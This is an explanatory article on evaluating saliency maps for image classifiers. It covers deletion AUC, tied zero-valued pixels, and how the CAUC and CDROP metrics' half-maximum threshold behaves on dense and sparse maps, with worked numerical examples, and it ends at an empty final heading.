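# Dense saliency maps and deletion metrics that assume many zero-valued pixels

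## Saliency maps, deletion curves, and what makes a map dense or sparse

A saliency map is an array that scores each pixel or small patch of an image by its importance to a model's output. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class. A map normally concerns one class, and its scores form a heatmap when drawn in colour over the picture. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) shows a photograph of several sheep in which a network also detected a cow. The map for "cow" was brightest over the one black sheep, perhaps because the training data held few black sheep.

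Different methods produce different maps for the same prediction, and nobody has a correct map to compare them with. One common test, deletion, removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, runs the classifier again, and measures how far the predicted probability falls. Some deletion metrics remove only pixels whose saliency value passes a cut-off, which suits maps that are mostly zeros. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha and colleagues (2025) criticised this rule because many maps are not mostly zeros, which they said makes the scores unstable and hard to compare. How far the criticism applies depends on how a deletion metric uses a map's values, and the ordinary version uses them only to rank the pixels.

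### The deletion curve

The idea began with a test on handwritten digits in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach et al., 2015). The paper introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output score back through its layers until every pixel has a positive or negative share of it. To check these shares, Bach and colleagues flipped pixels from black to white or white to black. Flipping the pixels with the largest positive shares first quickly lowered the score for the correct digit and could turn a three into an eight. The score fell only slowly when they started with the pixels whose shares were closest to zero.

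Flipping works for digits because nearly every pixel is black or white. For photographs, Samek, Binder and colleagues replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, starting with the most important square (*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, 2015). They averaged the fall in the classifier's score over the first 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. A larger average fall meant a better map. LRP maps did better than maps from two older methods on three data sets, with 5,040 images from each.

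Petsiuk and colleagues gave the deletion test the form that most people now use. They preferred it to human judgement because it doesn't compare the map with a box that a person drew around the object. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, a map that highlights the road is right about the classifier but would score worse in such a comparison.

The procedure takes an image, a class, a map and a classifier. First record the classifier's probability for the class on the whole image. Sort the pixels by saliency value, highest first. Replace the next batch of pixels with a fill, which is black in Petsiuk and colleagues' algorithm, run the classifier on the damaged image, and record the new probability. Carry on until no pixels remain. The recorded probabilities, plotted against the share of pixels removed, form the deletion curve, and the area beneath it is the deletion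 AUC (area under the curve). If $h_0$ is the probability on the intact image and $h_n$ the probability after the last of $n$ equal batches, the trapezoidal rule gives

$$\text{deletion AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{h_0}{2} + h_1 + \dots + h_{n-1} + \frac{h_n}{2}\right).$$

A lower deletion AUC is better, since a good map ranks the decisive pixels first and removing them makes the curve drop early. The insertion metric starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a higher AUC is better.

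For example, an image might be divided into four patches, A to D, with the classifier giving the correct class a probability of 0.9. Deleting the patches in the order A, B, C, D lowers the probability to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the area under the deletion curve is 0.30. Deleting them in the reverse order gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and the area is 0.60. The order of deletion alone doubles the score, even though both curves start and end at the same probabilities.

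Differences between real methods are much smaller. Using ResNet50, a standard network, on ImageNet photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues reported a deletion AUC of 0.108 for their method, RISE, against 0.122 for LIME, which scores whole segments of the image, and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, which builds its map from the network's internal activations and gradients. The insertion scores were 0.727, 0.694 and 0.677 in the same order. Gaps of one or two hundredths decide such rankings, so it matters whether anything other than map quality can change the score by that much.

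### Where zeros come from

A saliency map is sparse if most of its pixels are exactly zero and dense if most of them are not. A map with one bright spot on a dark background may look sparse, but it is dense if every background pixel has a tiny positive value. Other authors use "sparse" more loosely. Samek and colleagues wanted maps to be "as sparse and non-random as possible" and measured this by the size of the map's compressed image file, which is a sensible check for clutter but does not count zeros.

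Exact zeros mostly come from clipping. Many methods produce negative values for pixels that count against the class, and a designer who wants to show only the supporting evidence sets every negative value to zero. (The operation has the name ReLU, for rectified linear unit, from the part of a neural network that does the same thing.)

Clipping removes far more when it follows a subtraction. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, wanted maps that explain why a network prefers one class to another. One of their photographs shows a screwdriver, to which the network gave a probability of 0.49, with 0.38 for "syringe". The ordinary Grad-CAM maps for the two classes were almost identical and so no help in telling them apart. Xie and colleagues therefore subtract one map from the other and clip:

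$$\hat H_A(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; H_A(x) - H_B(x)\bigr),$$

where $H_A(x)$ and $H_B(x)$ are the values of pixel $x$ in the maps for class A and its rival B. Any pixel that matters as much to the syringe as to the screwdriver drops to zero, along with any pixel that matters more to the syringe. For "screwdriver" the handle remains; the same operation in reverse leaves the shaft for "syringe".

When a picture holds several objects, the method clips twice. In a photograph that the network labels with a cello, a violin, two kinds of guitar and a banjo, it first finds the region that supports the cello and violin as a group over the other instruments. It then contrasts cello with violin within that region and sets everything outside it to zero. Two rounds of clipping can easily leave most pixels at zero, although the formulas don't guarantee this.

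It matters where in the calculation negative values are clipped. Deconvolution, one of the older methods that Samek and colleagues tested, discards negative signals at every rectifying layer on the way back from output to image. Its maps were still noisier and less compressible than those of LRP, which keeps negative evidence. This may be because the filters in later steps of the backward pass spread the remaining signal over neighbouring pixels, so values set to zero partway through can lead to nonzero pixels in the final map.

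Methods without a final clip tend to leave few zeros, for reasons one can read off their formulas. A gradient map measures how much a small change in a pixel would change the output. In the version that Samek and colleagues describe, it combines the gradients for red, green and blue into a single length, and a length is zero only if all three gradients are. RISE is a clearer case still. It hides random parts of the image, 8,000 times over for ResNet50, and gives each pixel the average probability across the trials, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each:

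$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\bigr].$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's probability for the class, $I \odot M$ is the image under a random mask $M$, and the condition is that pixel $\lambda$ is visible. If a pixel's visibility makes no difference to $f$, as with a pixel in an irrelevant corner of the sky, its value is the average probability over all masks, which is above zero. The whole background of a RISE map therefore has positive values. Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 lowers them, but only the pixels with the lowest value become exactly zero.

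### Ties

Zeros matter to deletion because they are all equal, and equal values have no order. In Samek and colleagues' definition, one location comes before another if and only if its value is strictly greater, so when two locations have the same value, neither comes first. A program still has to delete one of them first, so its sorting routine supplies an order that carries no information about importance, perhaps based on the pixels' positions in the array.

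In the toy image, suppose a clipped map gives patch A the value 0.9 and the other three patches zero. The program deletes A first, and the probability falls to 0.4 as before. The other three patches are tied, so the program could delete them in any of six orders. Suppose also that deleting A and D leaves a probability of 0.35, and that deleting A, C and D leaves 0.25. The same map then gets an area of 0.30 if the program deletes the rest in the order B, C, D, and 0.375 if the order is D, C, B. In a real sparse map, tens of thousands of pixels are tied, but their order has little effect on the area if the non-zero pixels hold most of the evidence, because the curve is then close to the bottom before any tied pixels are deleted.

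One remedy is to remove tied pixels together. The curve then has fewer and larger steps, but each step corresponds to a distinct value in the map. This suits methods that give a whole segment a single value. *Explainable artificial intelligence in deep learning–based detection of aortic elongation*, a study of chest X-rays, set single pixels to zero when it tested Grad-CAM and entire segments when it tested LIME. The remedy is less attractive for a map that is nine-tenths zeros, since the last step would delete nine-tenths of the image.

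Dense maps have much less of this problem, because when pixels hold distinct decimal values, nearly every pair has a definite order. Signed maps such as those of LRP even order the pixels that count against the class, which come last. Clipping negative values to zero destroys that part of the order. Taking absolute values is worse, because a strongly negative pixel can then move to the front of the deletion order. The documentation for the *Deletion* metric in Xplique, a software toolbox for explaining neural networks, warns against taking absolute values for this reason.

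### Only the ranking counts

The deletion procedure uses saliency values only to sort the pixels. If the top two pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.89, they are deleted in the same order as if they had values of 0.9 and 0.0001, so the classifier receives the same modified images and the curve is the same. In practice, the metric doesn't use even the full ranking. Xplique deletes pixels in ten steps by default, or about 5,000 at a time for a 224 by 224 image, and the order of pixels within a step doesn't affect the curve.

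Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, demonstrated this on a map produced by Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, for a network that identifies bird species. They multiplied all the map's values by a coefficient and applied the softmax function, which raises the number *e* to the power of each value and divides each result by their total. A larger coefficient concentrates the map on its peak. Their four versions ranged from a broad highlighted area to a narrow spot, but all four had the same deletion AUC and the same insertion AUC. Both metrics use only the order of the pixels, which doesn't change when the values are multiplied by a positive number or passed through softmax. The same result would therefore hold for any map or network.

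The same treatment of the four-patch image looks like this, with the clipped map added for comparison.

| Map | A | B | C | D | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Softmax, coefficient 1 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Softmax, coefficient 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.30 |
| All but the highest set to zero | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 to 0.375 |

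Gomez and colleagues presented it as a defect that deletion AUC ignores the size of saliency values, since two maps that look quite different can get the same score. They proposed further metrics that account for the values, including one for how concentrated a map is. Their criticism is fair if the purpose is to judge what a person will take from the map. But because the metric ignores the size of the values, a map can have no zeros, or a background full of small positive values, without getting a worse deletion AUC. If either kind of map causes problems for this metric, it is the sparse one, because many of its pixels have tied values.

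Unlike the softmax treatment, changing the spatial extent of a map can change how its pixels are ranked. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) tests a method that scores the cells of a grid laid over the image, and reports that coarser grids gave more spread-out maps and better insertion scores, while sharper maps were better suited to deletion. Changing the grid changes the ranking, so the classifier receives different damaged images.

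Stopping early does not change the argument either. Most researchers delete the whole image, but according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) stop at 15% because images look less like the training data as more pixels are deleted. In each case the experimenter chooses the percentage beforehand and applies it to every map. The map's values affect which pixels are deleted only through their ranking.

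A map's values affect the result when the metric uses them to decide how much to delete. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) distinguishes explanations that give every feature a value from those that name a set of important features, and notes that turning values into a set requires a rule. The most common rule selects the *k* features with the highest values, where *k* is the same whatever the values are. If the rule instead uses a cut-off at some fraction of the map's maximum, as Xie and colleagues do in their metrics CAUC and CDROP, the size of the set depends on the values. With a cut-off at half the maximum, the original map in the table above loses two patches, the flatter softmax version loses three, and the sharper one loses one, although all three maps rank the patches identically.

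## How CAUC and CDROP use a threshold

Deletion AUC measures how well a map locates the evidence for a single class. Xie and colleagues designed CAUC and CDROP for maps that compare one class with another. Their method of building these maps produces zero-valued pixels, which the metrics' threshold is meant to handle.

### Why cello and not violin?

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things, calls the event the fact and the alternative the foil. For example, "Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave the door closed, but not for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that too. Contrastive questions can also be easier to answer than plain ones.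 *Explainable AI* (2017), following Lipton, argues that one needs to know only how the two cases differ, not every cause of the event.

A saliency map for "cello" can fail in the same way as Elizabeth's answer. For Xie and colleagues' photograph of several instruments, ResNet50 assigned probabilities of 0.839 to cello, 0.081 to acoustic guitar, 0.036 to banjo, 0.021 to violin and 0.008 to electric guitar. The ordinary maps for cello and violin highlight the same object, much as the maps for screwdriver and syringe did.

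Building a contrastive map starts with choosing the foil. Earlier researchers had used all the other classes, the second most probable class, or a class the user picked. Xie and colleagues choose classes that the network tends to confuse. They run the network on its training images, list the top classes for each image, and group classes that often appear on the same lists into "confusion clusters". Screwdrivers and syringes end up close together because they look alike, while computer mice and keyboards share a cluster because they often appear in the same photograph.

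Subtracting the violin map from the cello map and clipping negative values to zero, as described in the previous section, then gives the map for "cello rather than violin". Suppose the cello map gives 0.8 to the lower body of the instrument, 0.7 to the strings and 0.6 to the neck, while the violin map gives them 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6. The result is 0.5 for the lower body and zero for the strings and neck. The real maps for the photograph are similar, with the contrastive map for cello highlighting the bottom of the body and the one for violin highlighting the middle of the strings.

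### The contrastive score

If a map has found what makes the network prefer cello to violin, deleting its top pixels should lower the probability of cello and raise that of violin. Deletion AUC would record only the fall. Xie and colleagues therefore combine the two probabilities in one number, the contrastive score:

$$s(r) = P(c \mid x_r)\,\bigl(1 - P(C' \mid x_r)\bigr).$$

Here $c$ is the class the map explains, $C'$ is its rival, and $x_r$ is the image after the $r-1$ highest-ranked pixels are deleted, so $s(1)$ is the score of the intact image. If there are several rivals, $P(C')$ is the sum of their probabilities. The score falls when the probability of $c$ falls or $P(C')$ rises. For the cello, $s(1)$ is 0.839 × (1 − 0.021), or about 0.82. For the screwdriver, for which syringe was a close rival, it is 0.49 × (1 − 0.38), or about 0.30.

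In the four-patch image from the previous section, deleting patches A and B lowered the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.4 and then to 0.2. If the same deletions raise the probability of a rival class from 0.05 to 0.3 and then to 0.4, the contrastive score falls from 0.855 to 0.28 and then to 0.12.

### The cut-off at half the maximum

Xie and colleagues do not follow this curve to the end. They count a pixel as δ-salient if its value is at least a fraction δ of the highest value in the map,

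$$H(x) \ge \delta \max_{x'} H(x'),$$

and they set δ to 0.5 in their experiments. If $n_\delta$ pixels pass this test and the image has $n$ pixels in all, then

$$\text{CAUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n_\delta} s(r).$$

A lower CAUC is better, as with deletion AUC. In the four-patch image, two patches pass the threshold δ, so CAUC is (0.855 + 0.28)/4, or about 0.28. The sum includes the score for the intact image but not the score after the last δ-salient deletion. Leaving out that score has a noticeable effect with two patches but a trivial one with two thousand pixels.

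CAUC values are small because the sum covers only the δ-salient pixels but is divided by the number of pixels in the whole image. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for these networks, a map with 2,000 δ-salient pixels cannot have a CAUC above 0.04, even if deleting them has no effect. A CAUC of 0.006 and a deletion AUC of 0.108 are therefore on different scales. In a 2024 talk on the work of Xie and colleagues, Nevin Zhang defined CAUC on his slides as the area under the contrastive score curve and left out the cut-off. Someone who worked from the slides would delete the whole image and could get a much larger number.

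Xie and colleagues give two reasons for the threshold. It focuses the test on the most salient pixels, and it leaves out the many zero-valued pixels in their contrastive maps, because those pixels have no meaningful order.

Neither reason gives much basis for choosing a particular cut-off. Any cut-off above zero would exclude the zeros. Concentrating on the top pixels requires a higher cut-off, but keeping only the top 5% of pixels, for example, would also do that, although in a very sparse map that 5% could include zeros. Xie and colleagues give no argument for half the maximum in particular. Their rule can also be applied to any map with a positive maximum, even one without zeros.

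### CDROP and its penalty

Different maps have different numbers of δ-salient pixels, so when Xie and colleagues compare maps by CAUC, they stop every sum at the smallest of these numbers. That leaves some δ-salient pixels of the other maps untested. They introduced CDROP, the weighted drop in contrastive score, to take all of them into account:

$$\text{CDROP} = \frac{s(1) - s(n_\delta + 1)}{\log_2\!\left(1 + \dfrac{\max(n_\delta, \tau)}{\tau}\right)}, \qquad \tau = 0.05\,n.$$

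The numerator of CDROP is the drop in the contrastive score after every δ-salient pixel is deleted, which is 0.855 − 0.12 = 0.735 in the four-patch image. The scores partway through deletion don't affect it. The denominator penalizes marking too much of the image. A higher CDROP is better.

The penalty has no effect when δ-salient pixels make up 5% of the image or less, because the fraction inside the logarithm is then 1 and log₂(1 + 1) = 1. Above 5%, the penalty grows slowly. It is 2 when 15% of the pixels are δ-salient, 3 at 35%, and about 4.4 if every pixel passes the cut-off. A map that marks 15% of the image therefore needs twice the fall of a map that marks 5% to get the same CDROP. A penalty proportional to the number of pixels would require three times the fall.

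Xie and colleagues added the penalty because too many salient pixels can distract the viewer. They chose a logarithm because of the Weber–Fechner law, which holds that the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each further increase is felt less. They applied this law to the number of highlighted pixels by analogy, and their experiments did not test whether it holds there. CDROP thus combines a measurement of the network with an assumption about the viewer, and either can produce a low score.

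### The original test

Xie and colleagues drew 10,000 images at random from the ImageNet validation set and explained the predictions of ResNet50 and another standard network, GoogleNet. For each image they took the network's top classes until the total probability passed 0.95, with a maximum of five. They compared four ways of explaining these classes, each built on ordinary maps from either Grad-CAM or RISE:

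- SWOX gives each class its ordinary map, with no contrast.
- CWOX-1sA subtracts from each class's map the map for all the other top classes together, and clips.
- CWOX-1sB, a method from Wang and Vasconcelos, multiplies the class's map by an inverted map of the other classes.
- CWOX-2s is their own two-stage method, which contrasts the clusters and then the classes within each cluster.

In the table, each cell gives CAUC in thousandths and then CDROP in hundredths.

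| Method | ResNet50, Grad-CAM | ResNet50, RISE | GoogleNet, Grad-CAM | GoogleNet, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWOX | 7.54 / 6.84 | 5.18 / 8.19 | 5.93 / 6.56 | 3.36 / 7.68 |
| CWOX-1sA | 7.19 / 7.01 | 4.65 / 8.35 | 5.37 / 6.59 | 3.12 / 7.73 |
| CWOX-1sB | 7.68 / 5.22 | 4.96 / 7.01 | 6.12 / 5.05 | 3.24 / 6.32 |
| CWOX-2s | 5.78 / 8.21 | 4.08 / 8.97 | 4.47 / 7.64 | 2.78 / 8.32 |

The two-stage method has the best score in every column on both metrics. Its CAUC is 17% to 25% lower than that of the ordinary maps, and its CDROP is 8% to 20% higher. (One sentence in the paper ranks CWOX-1sA below CWOX-1sB in all cases. The scores show the reverse, as does an earlier passage in the same paper, so the authors probably swapped the letters.)

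The test somewhat favours the two-stage method, CWOX-2s. Every comparison is between a class and the other classes in its confusion cluster, and the second stage of CWOX-2s builds its map for exactly that contrast. CWOX-1sA instead contrasts a class with all the other top classes, and SWOX doesn't contrast it with any. The scores are therefore good evidence that the two-stage maps do what they were designed to do, but weaker evidence that the other methods are bad at their own tasks.

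The averages also give little weight to improbable classes. The rule for choosing top classes would select cello, acoustic guitar and banjo from the photograph of instruments, but not violin, so cello would have no other class in its cluster to be compared with. For acoustic guitar against banjo, the contrastive score starts at 0.081 × (1 − 0.036), so CDROP cannot exceed about 0.08 however good the map is. For banjo against acoustic guitar, the limit is about 0.03. Pairs like these help to explain why the average CDROP is so low, and why it depends mostly on images in which the network gave its class a high probability.

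Xie and colleagues also ran the two-stage method with four methods supplying the ordinary maps. For ResNet50, RISE had the best CDROP at 0.090, followed by Grad-CAM at 0.080, MWP (which traces a class's probability back through the network) at 0.074 and LIME at 0.049. The average number of δ-salient pixels was 1,282 for RISE, 2,029 for Grad-CAM, 2,464 for LIME and 4,194 for MWP. If the images were 224 by 224 pixels, the penalty starts at about 2,509. Only MWP's average is above that threshold, so the penalty must have lowered the scores of at least some MWP maps. The penalty cannot be the main reason for LIME's poor result unless a minority of LIME's maps had far more δ-salient pixels than the rest.

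### The user study

Xie and colleagues then asked 60 postgraduate students from a machine learning course and 60 first-year undergraduates to match two heatmaps with two confusable labels, such as ambulance and police van. Each participant saw maps from only one method, based on RISE and ResNet50, and practised with feedback before the real trials. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Method | Accuracy, postgraduates | Accuracy, undergraduates |
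|---|---|---|
| SWOX | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| CWOX-1sB | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| CWOX-2s | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Participants who saw the two-stage maps were also more confident, scoring 3.6 and 3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.6 and 1.4 for those who saw ordinary maps. In the ambulance example, the two-stage map for "ambulance" highlights a red cross, but the map for "police van" does not.

The study supports the maps better than the metrics. With RISE and ResNet50, CAUC ranks the three methods in the same order as the participants' accuracy did. CDROP, whose penalty is supposed to reflect what a viewer can use, ranks the ordinary maps above CWOX-1sB, 0.082 to 0.070, although participants did worse with the ordinary maps. The evidence is thin, since it concerns only three methods and the 95% confidence intervals for accuracy with the ordinary maps and with CWOX-1sB overlap slightly in both groups. The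 study also used only label pairs selected by a vote of ten AI researchers.

### The objection to multiplication

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha and colleagues criticise the contrastive score as well as the threshold. They argue that multiplying the probabilities makes CAUC hard to interpret and unfair to a map when the rival class starts with a low probability.

The contrastive score's formula has a weakness when the rival's probability stays close to zero. The second factor is then close to 1, so the score is nearly the same as $P(c)$. As a result, CAUC measures little about the contrast between the two classes and is much like an ordinary deletion AUC that stops early.

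Even a strong rival has limited influence on the score. The probabilities of all the classes add up to 1, so $1 - P(C')$ is never less than $P(c)$, and therefore

$$P(c)^2 \le s \le P(c).$$

Because these limits differ by at most 0.25, the score depends mostly on the class's own probability, regardless of the rival. The difference is largest when $P(c)$ is 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when $P(c)$ is 0.1 or 0.9.

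For example, suppose one map highlights the features that distinguish a cello from a violin, and another covers the whole instrument. Deleting the salient pixels of either map lowers the probability of cello from 0.84 to 0.10. The probability of violin rises from 0.02 to 0.80 with the distinguishing map, but stays at 0.02 with the whole-instrument map, where the lost probability spreads over unrelated classes. The contrastive score falls by 0.80 for the distinguishing map and by 0.73 for the other, a small gap for such different results. If the score subtracted the rival's probability instead of multiplying by one minus that probability, the falls would be 1.52 and 0.74.

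Elisha and colleagues describe the consequence differently, writing that the product gives informative maps "misleadingly low" CAUC values, as though low were bad. But low CAUC is good both in Xie and colleagues' paper and in the results table of *Rethinking Saliency Maps*. A rival with a low probability keeps the second factor high, so if the product penalised a good map, its CAUC would be misleadingly high. Elisha and colleagues also give the example of a map that "effectively suppresses class B", the rival, whereas Xie and colleagues want the rival to gain probability as pixels are deleted. Perhaps Elisha and colleagues were thinking of a metric on which higher is better, such as CDROP. A CAUC value can be misleadingly low in the opposite sense, when a map that merely covers the whole object scores well because deleting the object removes the evidence for its class.

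This problem is separate from the threshold. Elisha and colleagues' replacement metric, CCS, takes the difference of the two probabilities. This would give the rival more weight, but on its own it would not change which pixels are δ-salient.

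## How the spread of values decides how many pixels are deleted

Elisha and colleagues' objection to the threshold fills only two sentences of *Rethinking Saliency Maps*. It can be set out in four steps:

1. A cut-off at a fraction of the maximum suits maps with many zero-valued pixels.
2. Some localised methods, and some methods for transformers (networks that process an image as a grid of patches), tend to produce dense maps, which lack those zeros.
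3. On a dense map, the cut-off can remove only a small part of the salient region.
4. The scores are therefore unstable, and they compare poorly across maps whose values are spread differently.

Elisha and colleagues reasonably extend the objection to CDROP, since CAUC and CDROP both depend on $n_\delta$, the number of pixels whose value is at least a fraction δ of the map's maximum. The claim that the maps are dense needs empirical evidence, but simple arithmetic is enough to check the other steps.

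### Ten pixels

In a map of ten pixels with the values 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1, six pixels pass when δ is 0.5, the value Xie and colleagues used in their experiments. The six include the pixel at exactly 0.5. The table shows the effect of changing the values without changing their order.

| Map | Highest value | Cut-off | δ-salient pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.5 | 6 |
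| Every value squared | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Square root of every value | 1.0 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 added to every value | 2.0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Only the top value raised, to 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

All five maps rank the pixels identically, so they have the same deletion AUC. A metric that stops at the cut-off deletes anywhere from one pixel to the whole image, depending on the map. None of the maps contains a zero, so the number of zeros cannot explain these differences.

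### Which changes matter

If $M$ is the map's highest value, the cut-off is $\delta M$. Multiplying every value by the same positive number scales the cut-off by that number, so the count stays the same. The count also stays the same if the values move to other places in the image, or if values below the cut-off change but remain below it.

Adding a constant $b$ to every value does matter. The condition becomes $H(x) + b \ge \delta(M + b)$, which rearranges to

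$$H(x) \ge \delta M - (1-\delta)\,b.$$

Adding a positive constant to every value lowers the cut-off on the original values, and a large enough constant puts every pixel above it. Raising the values to a power $p$ has the same effect as replacing δ with $\delta^{1/p}$. With δ at 0.5, squaring a map gives the same count as using the original map with δ at about 0.71, and taking square roots is equivalent to lowering δ to 0.25.

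After a softmax with coefficient $c$, as in the earlier four-patch example, a pixel passes a threshold set at a fraction $\delta$ of the maximum if its original value is within $\ln(1/\delta)/c$ of the highest original value. For $\delta = 0.5$, that distance is 0.69 when $c = 1$ and 0.07 when $c = 10$, so three patches passed in the flatter version of the example and only one in the sharper version.

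Applying an increasing function to the values leaves $n_\delta$ unchanged for every map and every δ only if the function multiplies them by a positive constant. A choice of δ therefore means little until one has also fixed how the values are transformed. Two researchers who both report δ = 0.5 are using different cut-offs if one squares the map first to get a cleaner picture.

A similar problem arises in research on eye movements, where a saliency map predicts where people will look. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) describes two ways of computing the area under a curve from such a map, with its values scaled from 0 to 1. One uses every distinct value in the map as a threshold, so the spread of the values makes no difference. The other uses fixed thresholds at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, which gives a poorer approximation unless the values are spread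 evenly over the range. If nearly all the pixels lie below 0.1, only the few others reach any of the ten thresholds above 0.

### What min–max scaling removes

Researchers often rescale maps before they score them. Min–max scaling subtracts the lowest value $m$ and divides by the range:

$$H'(x) = \frac{H(x) - m}{M - m}.$$

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of explanation methods for transformers and convolutional networks, takes the absolute value of every score and then applies min–max scaling, with the stated aim of keeping "arbitrary scale differences" out of the results. Scale differences don't affect $n_\delta$, because its threshold is relative. Min–max scaling is useful for $n_\delta$ because it subtracts the minimum, which removes a constant background.

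Min–max scaling the ten pixels changes the number of δ-salient pixels from 6 to 5 in the original map and from 10 to 5 in the map with 1 added. The squared map still has 3, the square-root map has 6, and the map with the raised top value still has 1. Scaling thus removes differences in scale and offset, but not differences in the shape of the distribution or the effect of an outlier at the top.

A low outlier can stop scaling from removing even the offset. If the lowest pixel in the map with 1 added were 0 instead of 1.1, scaling would subtract nothing, and nine of the ten pixels would pass the cut-off both before and after scaling.

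*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that in gradient maps and several related kinds of map, zero stands for no contribution to the prediction. Min–max scaling turns every zero in a signed map that runs from −1 to 1 into 0.5. A cut-off at half the maximum then counts all the pixels that contributed nothing as salient. Taking absolute values first avoids this, but pixels that count strongly against the class can then pass the cut-off along with those that support it.

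Scaling also hides how strong a map originally was. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) presents a method for mapping where a network detects a concept, and reports that scaling each map by its own minimum and maximum substantially raised the activation on images without the concept. A relative threshold has this weakness even without scaling, because every map with a positive maximum has at least one δ-salient pixel, however faint the map is.

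### Does the cut-off need zeros?

A larger example helps here. Suppose a map of 224 by 224 pixels shows one round spot, with the value $e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$ at a distance of $r$ pixels from its centre, and let σ be 20. The area in which the value is at least $t$ is

$$2\pi\sigma^2 \ln(1/t),$$

so about 1,742 pixels, or 3.5% of the image, reach half the maximum. This map is dense, because the value is positive everywhere, although it is tiny in the corners. Setting every value below 0.01 to zero makes the map sparse, with zeros in about 77% of the image. The count is still 1,742.

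The first step of the objection is therefore too strong. Xie and colleagues gave the zeros in their maps as a reason for using a threshold, but the threshold can also work well on a map with no zeros.

Zeros limit both how many pixels the metric deletes and how much saliency it leaves untested. If 90% of a map's pixels are zero, at most 10% of the image can be δ-salient, whatever the other values are. The untested pixels each have a value below $\delta M$, so their total value is less than $\delta M$ times the number of them that are not zero. A sparse map has few of these nonzero pixels compared with the size of the image, while in a dense map they can be nearly all of it.

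Even sparse maps can differ greatly in $n_\delta$. Xie and colleagues used four methods to build clipped two-stage maps for one question about one photograph, "why cello rather than violin?" The number of δ-salient pixels was 1,223 with RISE, 2,377 with Grad-CAM, 3,131 with LIME and 4,495 with MWP. The largest count is 3.7 times the smallest, even though the threshold was designed for maps of this kind.

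### Flat maps and peaked maps

The third step depends on what "salient region" means. If it means the δ-salient pixels, the metric removes the whole region by definition. Elisha and colleagues must mean something wider, such as the pixels that together hold most of the map's total value.

On this reading, the step describes something that can happen. A map could have 196 patches of equal size, one with the value 1.0 and the other 195 with 0.4. Only the first patch would pass the cut-off, and it would hold about 1.3% of the total value. If the other patches were zero, it would hold all of it. This example is the strongest case for the objection, and it does depend on the map being dense.

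A dense map can also make the metric delete too many pixels. If the 195 patches had the value 0.5 instead of 0.4, they would all pass, and the metric would delete the whole image. The round spot shows both kinds of failure. In the rows with a raised background, the peak stays at 1 and the spot rises from the background instead of from zero.

| Change to the map | δ-salient pixels (approximate) | Share of image |
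|---|---|---|
| None | 1,742 | 3.5% |
| One stray pixel with the value 1.5 | 724 | 1.4% |
| One stray pixel with the value 3 | 1 | 0.002% |
| Background raised to 0.3 | 3,149 | 6.3% |
| Background raised to 0.45 | 6,027 | 12.0% |
| Background raised to 0.49 | 9,882 | 19.7% |
| Background raised to 0.5 | 50,176 | 100% |

Elisha and colleagues mention only the danger of deleting too little. But a positive background, the most direct way for a map to lose its zeros, increases the number of pixels deleted. RISE maps have such a background before any rescaling. If the background were at 0.4 and the highest value in the map were 0.7, the cut-off would be 0.35 and the whole background would be deleted. Min–max scaling would largely fix this, but it would not help with a stray bright pixel.

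For the cello photograph, the count also rises with less contrast. Xie and colleagues report 2,377 δ-salient pixels (about 5% of the 224 by 224 image) for the two-stage Grad-CAM map, 7,686 (15%) for the map that contrasts cello with all the other top classes at once, and 12,402 (25%) for the ordinary map. The ordinary map lost about five times as many pixels as the two-stage map, which has the most clipping. This is one image, and the number of exact zeros in the ordinary map is unknown, but the difference counts against the idea that maps with less clipping lose too few pixels.

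Both failures make CDROP nearly useless as a test of the map. When every pixel passes, the metric compares the intact image with a completely deleted one, so the order of the pixels has no effect. The penalty is then about 4.4. For the cello, whose contrastive score starts at 0.82, any completely flat map would get a CDROP of about 0.19 if the deleted image scores close to zero. When a single pixel passes, the score usually barely falls, and the ranking of the other pixels has no effect.

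The number of pixels deleted depends on how many lie above half of the highest value, so density is neither necessary nor sufficient for the problem. The metric deletes too few pixels from a sparse map with one extreme pixel, but it works well on the dense map of a single round spot.

### Why the count is unstable

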